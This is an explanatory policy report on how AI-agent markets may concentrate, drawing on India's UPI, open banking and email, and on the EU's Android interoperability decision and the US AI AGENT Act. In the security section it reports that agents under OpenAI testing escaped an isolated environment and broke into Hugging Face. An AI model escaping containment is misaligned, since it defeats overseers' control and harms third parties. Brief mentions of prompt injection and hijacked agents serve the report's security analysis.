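Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The two apps alone contribute 45.1² + 31.9², or about 3,052, down from 3,674 in October 2024. The smaller apps could add at most 529, if one of them held the entire remaining 23%.

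The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, announced in November 2020 that no app should handle more than 30% of UPI volume. It gave existing large apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to December 31, 2026. Business Standard reports that a third postponement is likely, though NPCI had not decided as of November 30. An app that reaches the cap must stop signing up new users, but its existing users can keep using it.

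Even full compliance with the 30% cap could still leave the market concentrated. Three apps with 30% each and a fourth with 10% would score 2,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The market is also moving only slowly towards the cap by itself. PhonePe lost 2.6 percentage points in two years, and at that pace it would reach 30% in about 2038.

Small apps struggle partly because UPI payments are free, so they have no fee income to spend on attracting customers. India planned to introduce a fee on some payments to merchants above 2,000 rupees from October 15 (Hindustan Times, *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout*, 2026), but then postponed it until after the Diwali festival (VCCircle, *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali*, 2026). The fee still wasn't in place at the end of November, and that delay is holding up the decision on the cap.

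PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, denies that its size keeps competitors out. UPI has 450 million users, and Nigam says another 600 million people have yet to join. This is a reasonable point, since a newcomer doesn't have to persuade anyone to leave PhonePe. But reaching those people still takes money, and Google can wait longer for a profit than a start-up can.

UPI's concentration also does less harm than one would expect from the index. PhonePe can't cut its users off from people who use other apps, and a user who dislikes it can install another app and connect the same bank account. Agents may be harder to leave, because much of an agent's value comes from what it has learned about its user, while a payment app needs to know very little. Two apps dominate UPI even though the network is open and switching is easy, so open protocols alone are unlikely to prevent similar concentration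 among agents.

### Connection companies and email

US open banking has a different point of control, the data aggregator. Banks and apps have a common data standard from FDX, but many apps still reach banks through an aggregator like Plaid. Every bank that Plaid adds makes it more useful to apps, and a new aggregator has to match that coverage before it can compete.

A dominant aggregator can still threaten a larger company in another market. In 2020 Visa agreed to buy Plaid for $5.3 billion. The Justice Department sued to block the deal, alleging that Visa wanted to eliminate a company that could use its bank connections to offer cheaper payments than debit cards. The companies abandoned the deal in January 2021. Plaid's power also has limits, as JPMorgan's demand for fees showed. An aggregator can replace a small app that uses its service much more easily than it can replace the country's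 largest bank.

Email has had an open protocol for sending messages since 1982. Anyone can still run a mail server and reach Gmail users without a contract with Google. But because sending email costs so little, it also brought spam, and the large mailbox providers had to decide which senders to trust. In February 2024, Google began requiring anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules, and Microsoft followed in 2025. The rules are sensible and rely on open standards, but a sender that objects has little choice because too many of its readers use Gmail.

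Agents that sign their requests could end up subject to similar rules. If a few companies filter most of the traffic to websites, their definition of a trustworthy agent will apply in practice, whatever a standards body decides.

Email also shows why people need to be able to keep their identity when they switch providers. Someone who leaves Gmail can't take their gmail.com address with them, as they could a phone number, and has to give a new address to every bank, shop and friend. People who use their own domain avoid this, but few bother to set one up.

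### What the French competition authority found

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into AI agents in January 2026 and published its opinion in July. According to *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market in May. That figure predates Muse and covers a market that consisted mostly of chatbots. The opinion is advisory and accuses no company of breaking the law.

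The authority found that starting an agent company is easier than growing one. A newcomer can rent a model through an API or download an open one, but it then has to compete for users with Copilot inside Microsoft Office, Gemini inside Android and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Users often try several agents at once, which limits lock-in, but they have trouble moving their history between them.

The Autorité de la concurrence sees benefits for innovation in protocols but warns that a single company could gain control of a standard, or that incompatible standards could split the internet. Its English summary, *AI agents*, adds that newcomers may have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

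The authority also tested how agents choose their sources. It asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 questions about things to buy and 200 follow-up questions about completing the purchase. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4% of the product questions but cited it in only 1.0% of the answers. For the follow-up questions, Gemini relied heavily on Idealo, a price comparison site, and Cdiscount, a French shop. The authority said the results were not statistically significant. They don't show that either company favoured anyone, but a user would find it hard to notice if one did, because ChatGPT's citations gave almost no sign of the site it consulted most.

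AI agents sent less than 5% of French online shops' traffic at the time, and the authority thinks this could approach 25% by 2030. Its six recommendations mostly ask governments to use the laws they already have:

1. Enforce existing rules fully, and prefer guidance to new legislation. Any new law should come from the EU.
2. Watch large companies' investments in rival agent providers, whether users can really choose an agent other than the default, and how agents rank what they recommend.
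3. Make sure agent providers get fair access to the cloud marketplaces that distribute AI models.
4. Help users compare agents, and have regulators and technical experts examine how agents work.
5. Encourage companies to let outside agents work with their services, and let users switch agents without losing much information.
6. Develop shopping standards openly, so that no dominant company controls them.

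The fifth recommendation could do the most to prevent lock-in, but in it the authority only invites companies to act. A provider whose main advantage is two years of knowledge about Ana has little reason to accept. The authority's preference for guidance is also rather optimistic, because it expects the market to change very fast. When it published the opinion, no agent in France could complete a purchase, and less than five months later OpenAI brought Dots to the European Economic Area.

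### Should Big Tech have to give something back?

Birch writes that British banks resent having to share customers' data with large technology companies that don't have to share theirs in return. He argues that if a bank's data gives it an unfair advantage, Facebook's data does too. In Australia, companies that take banking data must be willing to share their own.

The complaint is partly out of date in the EU, where the DMA requires gatekeepers to let users transfer the data they generate on their platforms, continuously and free of charge. A bank could therefore receive some of Ana's data from Google if she agreed. But even with equal rights, Google would probably benefit more, because it would learn more from her salary and spending than the bank would from her search history.

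Reciprocity would be a useful principle for shops and agents. Amazon's AI buys things from other retailers' websites, so a rule could require Amazon to admit other companies' agents on the terms it expects for its own agent. Amazon would then have a reason to support fair terms, because the same terms would apply to both its shop and its agent.

The reciprocity principle has two problems. A start-up with no shop and no customer data has nothing to offer in return, so a strict rule would shut out the companies that most need access. The rule would also punish users for what their provider does. If an airline could block Muse because Meta blocks other agents from WhatsApp, Ana couldn't change her flight because of a dispute that has nothing to do with her. It would be better to impose the duty only on large companies and have a regulator fine those that refuse. The Data Act more bluntly bars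 gatekeepers from receiving the data at all.

### When would control spread?

Marro and Torr's outcome is more likely if users can take their agent's memory and permissions to a competitor, phones let several assistants work equally well, and services admit any agent that meets published requirements. Small providers would also need a source of income, as UPI's small apps do. Open models would protect them from losing access to the technology they depend on.

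The outcome that Kapoor and colleagues fear is more likely if each phone has one privileged assistant, if that assistant's memory stays with its provider, and if sellers can pay for its recommendations without users knowing. Acting late also makes it harder to prevent. NPCI announced its cap when two apps already dominated UPI, and six years later still hasn't enforced it. Enforcement means turning away new users who want those apps, which becomes more unpopular as the apps grow.

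At the moment, a few large companies seem more likely to share most of the market than a monopoly or thousands of independent agents are to take it over. MCP has made it easy to connect an agent to a service, and the biggest technology companies are competing hard for users. That competition gives Ana some protection, because she can leave Muse for Dots if Meta's recommendations get worse. It gives much less protection to someone who runs their own agent. If the large companies make deals with shops and banks that cover only their own agents, an independent agent could follow every open protocol and still have access to few services.

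## What do the first access rules written for AI agents require?

In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival agents the same access to Android phones as its own agent, Gemini. Later that month, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a US bill that would let people send agents to the largest online platforms. Google has to obey the Commission's decision while it appeals, but the decision covers only access to the phone, so an airline or a shop can still refuse the agent. The US bill would give agents access to the services themselves, but it is a long way from becoming law. Neither the decision nor the bill specifies who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

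### Eleven features of Android

The DMA already requires Google to give outside developers free access to the Android features its own services use. The Commission's decision of July 16 specifies what this means for AI services, from translation tools to agents. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that such a decision is binding, but involves no accusation of lawbreaking and can't include a fine. If Google disobeyed, the Commission could open a separate investigation and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

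About 60% of Europe's mobile users have an Android device, and Gemini has many of the functions an agent needs almost to itself, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The Commission could have brought an ordinary competition case instead, but Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that those can take a decade to produce a remedy. The decision covers 11 features in four groups:

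| Group | Feature | What a rival agent could do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the agent | Home button | Open when the user holds the button | No |
| | Wake word | Answer to its own version of "Hey Google", even with the screen off | No |
| Knowing the context | Stored app data | Search the data that apps keep on the phone, all in one place | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unasked, such as showing a booking number during a call | Yes |
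| | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Taking action | Structured integration | Run functions that an app offers, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Operate an app's screens in a separate background window | Yes |
| | System integration | Change settings, such as the screen's brightness | Yes |
| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device models | Use AI models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
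| | Other on-device models | Install and run its own models on the terms Google's enjoy | No |
| | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google can demand a certificate from an agent that dims the screen but not from one that listens through the microphone, which seems odd. This may matter less than it appears, because ordinary apps can already ask users for microphone access. But live access to everything on the screen is surely at least as sensitive as access to stored emails.

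Access has to be free and as effective as Google's own. Google can't hide it behind awkward settings or reserve it for the phone's default assistant, which has been a serious obstacle for rivals. When Google adds a new function to one of the 11 features, other companies must get it at the same time as Gemini. The duty also covers Android phones from other manufacturers, and Google has to do the work itself rather than pass it on to those manufacturers.

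### Asking the app or imitating the user

Structured integration works through AppFunctions, the Android system that lets apps offer functions to assistants. The user decides which agents may call these functions. Google has to offer functions from eight of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages. Other developers can choose how many to offer.

Screen automation works even if an app's developer has done nothing to support it, because the agent operates the app as the user would, in a window the user doesn't see. The Commission's example is an agent that opens a shopping list in one app and orders each item in a supermarket's app. Its explanation of screen automation mentions the user's consent but not the developer's.

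This could give agents a way into apps whose makers would rather keep them out. However, the decision binds only Google, so a supermarket could still ban agents and block the ones it detects. It would have to decide whether to do the same to Gemini, since Gemini can already operate some apps' screens.

Structured integration is usually better for everyone when it exists, because an agent is less likely to make a mistake calling a function named "order item" than using a page of buttons. Screen automation is still valuable to users as a fallback. It also gives developers more reason to offer proper functions, because they know agents can operate their apps anyway.

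### Google helps to pick its rivals' examiners

For the five restricted features, Google can admit only AI services that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. It can't add commercial conditions. The timetable is:

- **February 1, 2027:** deadline for Google to publish draft terms for certification, so that the Commission and other companies can comment.
- **May 1, 2027:** deadline for the final terms. Google must also start accepting applications, and each applicant must get an answer within four weeks.
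- **August 1, 2027:** latest date for Android 18, which must include the features.
- **August 1, 2028:** latest date for Android 19, which must let several agents listen for their own wake words at once.

The Commission says independent third parties, along with Google, will certify services. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary on the decision, gives reasons to doubt their independence. Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. The restricted features are also the ones a rival needs most, because an agent that can't read or act in other apps can do little more than respond to a wake word and chat.

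Some of the criteria are vague, such as the requirement that an agent be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". No developer has eliminated prompt injection, so a strict examiner could fail almost any agent. The criteria must not discriminate, and the simplest way to show that they don't would be to give Gemini the same tests and publish the scores.

Google can also temporarily suspend a certified agent if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. Some such power is necessary, because a hijacked agent could empty people's accounts in the time an appeal would take. But Google judges the evidence itself, and Wolters Kluwer notes that Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps have a record of false alarms. A week's suspension could ruin a start-up, though it would hardly hurt a company like Meta.

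In March 2025, the Commission had taken a harder line with Apple, in a decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. It wrote that a gatekeeper can't decide which outsiders benefit from the DMA, and can't cite its distrust of them as a justification, because nobody else can verify that distrust. Wolters Kluwer calls the Android decision a blatant contradiction of this position, though it suggests that the Commission may consider agents riskier than devices. That would be a reasonable view, since an agent, unlike a pair of headphones, can be tricked into forwarding a password-reset link. The greater risk justifies certification, but it doesn't explain why Google should have so much control over the certifiers. US regulators ended a similar conflict of interest in 1975, when they took the approval of telephone equipment away from the phone companies.

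### Can anyone check that access is equal?

The Commission's April draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. Under the final decision, Google must supply a public version of its last report on each feature, and of the others only if the Commission asks. Wolters Kluwer borrows a distinction from political science between "police patrols", in which a regulator looks for violations itself, and "fire alarms", in which the people affected complain. Rivals can't complain about plans they haven't seen, so the Commission will have to do more of the monitoring itself.

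The Commission also dropped several requirements for Google to provide particular APIs. Google must now deliver the same result but can choose how. Outsiders can test a documented API fairly easily, while proving that a rival's agent works as well as Gemini may take long experiments. But the new wording would also make it harder for Google to comply by building bad APIs, as European banks did when they were required to provide them.

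Numerical limits would help more than either wording. In the Apple decision, the Commission set explicit limits on delay and data speed for one wireless feature. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* found that the April draft on Android listed the technical parts of wake-word detection but set no measurable standard for their performance. Without one, Google and a rival could argue for months about whether an extra half-second of delay counts as equal.

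### What Google has appealed

The Commission issued two decisions on July 16, one on Android and one ordering Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search, from January 2027. Google has appealed both decisions to the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. The headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) is confusing because it mentions only the search data.

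Google's warning of "irreversible harm" was about people's search queries. On Android, its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also argues that Android is already open.

Apple (2026) had made more detailed objections to the April draft. It warned that agents listening for wake words could record people by accident, and that letting agents read apps' data and act in apps would create further risks. It also said the draft conflicted with the EU's cybersecurity rules. Apple has an interest in the outcome because the same article of the DMA applies to iPhones.

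The Commission replies that users must consent to each kind of access, that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies, and that Google may take strictly necessary and proportionate steps to protect its system. Consent is the weakest of these safeguards because people who see many permission requests tend to approve nearly all of them. Certification is a better safeguard, but the Commission's earlier approach to Apple largely lacked it.

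Google's security argument is partly right, because every extra agent that can operate a phone gives attackers another target. But Gemini is also a target, and Google accepted that risk. To justify keeping rivals out, Google would have to show that their agents are less safe than its own, and a fair certification test would show whether they are.

*Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that the court will now consider the challenge. The ruling may well come after the August 2027 deadline, and Google must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

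### A right to appoint an agent

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill builds on the draft. Its main parts are a right for users to appoint agents, a duty on platforms to admit them, duties for agents, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator. The draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), also includes numbers and deadlines, some of which may differ in the introduced bill.

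The bill's term for a protected agent is a "custodial user agent". The user must authorise it expressly, for a limited range of tasks, and must be able to revoke that authority. It can then handle the user's online interactions, purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". It gets no access that its user lacks. This is close to the delegation principle that Pattison and colleagues propose.

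The draft requires a consumer platform to admit agents if the platform had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms can be social networks, shops, financial services or AI services. Amazon and Facebook would easily qualify, and ChatGPT probably would too. If so, a user who switched from ChatGPT to another AI service might be able to send a new agent into the old account to collect their history.

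A platform that connects to its own agent must offer competing agents a functionally equivalent connection. It also can't redesign its interface or rewrite its terms to shut them out. Amazon could therefore no longer block Muse while its own agent, Alexa for Shopping, worked normally.

### Registration and loyalty

An agent provider must register with the FTC before its agents can use these interfaces. The FTC can let providers vouch for themselves at first, but it or an approved certifier must evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft doesn't make clear whether an agent can start work before that evaluation is complete. 180 days is a long time for a product whose model may change several times a year, and the Android decision allows only four weeks.

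Certifiers would be more independent than under the Android decision. The FTC couldn't approve a certifier that a single platform or agent provider owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A certified agent would be presumed to meet its duties, but the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence.

People who run their own agents count as providers too, so a student with a home-made agent would have to register. Self-attestation could make this easy, but the duties might not be. An agent must:

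- keep the user's data reasonably secure, and use it only for the tasks the user has delegated
- never use the data for advertising, profiling or sale
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and avoid foreseeable harm
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records, which the user can see
- pass its authority to another agent only with the user's specific permission

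No contract or consent form can waive these duties. They resemble those of a lawyer or trustee, and would restrict Meta more than they would restrict a company that charges for subscriptions. Meta could probably still collect a commission when Muse completes a sale, but Muse couldn't recommend a worse product to earn it.

This last rule is carelessly drafted. It forbids conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Read literally, that covers benefits to the software but not to the provider, which collects the commission. The FTC would presumably read the rule to include the provider, but naming it explicitly would remove the doubt.

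The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek civil penalties, and the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation. Since the maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per violation, wrongly blocking 1,000 users' agents could in theory cost a platform over $50 million. Penalties would be calculated the same way for a small agent provider that broke the rules because of a bug. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue.

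### Traffic, fees and refusals

Platforms could set reasonable limits on how much agents use them and charge for use beyond those limits. Suppose Amazon let an agent load 200 pages a day for each user. If a provider's agents loaded 1,000, Amazon could charge for the other 800. Any fee would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and the provider could ask the FTC to review it. This would avoid the worst of JPMorgan's dispute with the aggregators, although "risk" is vague enough to cause legal disputes.

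Platforms would also set their own privacy and security standards, as far as a threat to the platform or its users' data reasonably requires. They would have to file these with the FTC, which would publish them. If Amazon then refused Muse under its standards, the process would go like this:

1. Amazon sends Meta its reasons and reports the refusal to the FTC, which makes the report public.
2. Meta gets 14 days to fix the problem. (The draft puts this number in brackets, which usually means that the drafters haven't settled it.) Amazon can keep Muse out until Meta shows that it meets the standards.
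3. Meta can appeal to the FTC, which can order access if the refusal was arbitrary or the information Amazon submitted didn't support it.

This is a large improvement on the notice that Muse users saw in September. But the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, so a platform could keep a rival's agent out for a whole Christmas season while an appeal is pending. The draft would also let a platform refuse agents whose providers haven't registered, agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, and agents whose users have withdrawn consent.

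NIST, the US standards agency, would have 180 days to identify open protocols for shopping, messaging, social media, personal finance and AI services, or to publish model standards where none exist. The standards would also cover delegation, with ways to show what an agent may do, check that its provider is registered, pass on a revocation in real time and create records that auditors can check. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a summary of Senator Mark Warner's proposals from his office, promises that the bill would let start-ups "compete on equal terms with the biggest tech companies", which common standards would help them do.

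However, the deadlines are in the wrong order. Platforms would have to give agent providers their interface documentation within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline. The draft also doesn't require platforms to adopt NIST's choices. The EU made a similar mistake with banks, which had already paid for several incompatible standards before anyone considered imposing a single one.

### What the bill leaves out

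Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill doesn't allocate losses among users, sellers, platforms and agent providers when an agent goes wrong. Its example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one far more expensive than they expected. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract. The June draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, but it doesn't mention harm to users.

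The bill also doesn't address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Assistant does. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, agents would instead enter through a separate "door", where platforms can check them and revoke their access. A browser-based agent would gain no new right and might even end up worse off, because a platform with an official interface for agents could argue that they no longer have any excuse for using the customer interface. If the official interface worked badly, users would miss having access through the customer interface, as fintechs did in Europe.

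Security is another concern. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Warner cited the incident when he presented his proposals. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the incident as a reason for the bill's security requirements and audit records, but also asks how many more ways into platforms compulsory access would give attackers.

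Independent agents could help people avoid manipulative web design and find better deals, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*.

The bill is unlikely to pass this year. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor at its introduction, when the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and Warner would have to introduce it again.

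### How the two compare

| | EU: Android decision | US: AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must open | Google | Platforms with over 50 million US customers |
| What they open | Features of the phone | Users' accounts |
| Who may enter | AI services the user chooses; Google can require certification for five features | Agents whose providers register with the FTC |
| Who certifies | Google and certifiers it approves | The FTC or certifiers it recognises |
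| Price | Free | Fees for use above reasonable limits |
| Grounds for refusal | Failing certification, evidence of serious harm, or a real threat to the system's integrity | No registration, failing published security standards, repeated fraud, or withdrawn consent |
| Duties of the agent | Certification criteria and existing EU law | Loyalty, care, privacy and record-keeping |
| Who bears losses | Left to other laws | Left to other laws |

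The thresholds and procedures in the US column are those of the June draft.

Two other countries have taken partial steps. Australia's 2024 law on action initiation could let agents act through accredited firms once a minister brings it into use, though it isn't specific to AI. Estonia's planned ID codes would identify agents but wouldn't require any service to admit them.

### Ana tries both

Suppose it is autumn 2027, and Ana is in Lisbon with an Android phone and an agent from a small European company. If the company has its certificate, the agent can find her booking in Gmail and move the entry in Google Calendar, because Google has to offer functions from both apps. If the airline's app offers a function for changing flights, the agent calls it. Otherwise, the agent opens the app in the background and taps through the screens. The airline can still block the agent. If the company has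 no certificate, Google can keep the agent out of all three apps, and all the agent can do is answer when Ana calls its name.

Suppose the bill has passed and she lives in Chicago, with a $150 limit. Her email and calendar provider would have to admit her registered agent, and so would her bank if it was one of the very largest. Her airline probably wouldn't have to, because the biggest US airlines carry about 20 million passengers a month, well below the threshold. Their frequent-flyer schemes have more members, but the draft doesn't specify how to count them. The agent could read about the flight in her email and add the new one to her calendar, but it might have no right to change the booking.

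If the agent got in and paid $190, its provider might have broken the duty to follow Ana's directions. The FTC could act if that kept happening. Neither the bill nor the Android decision would get Ana her $40 back.
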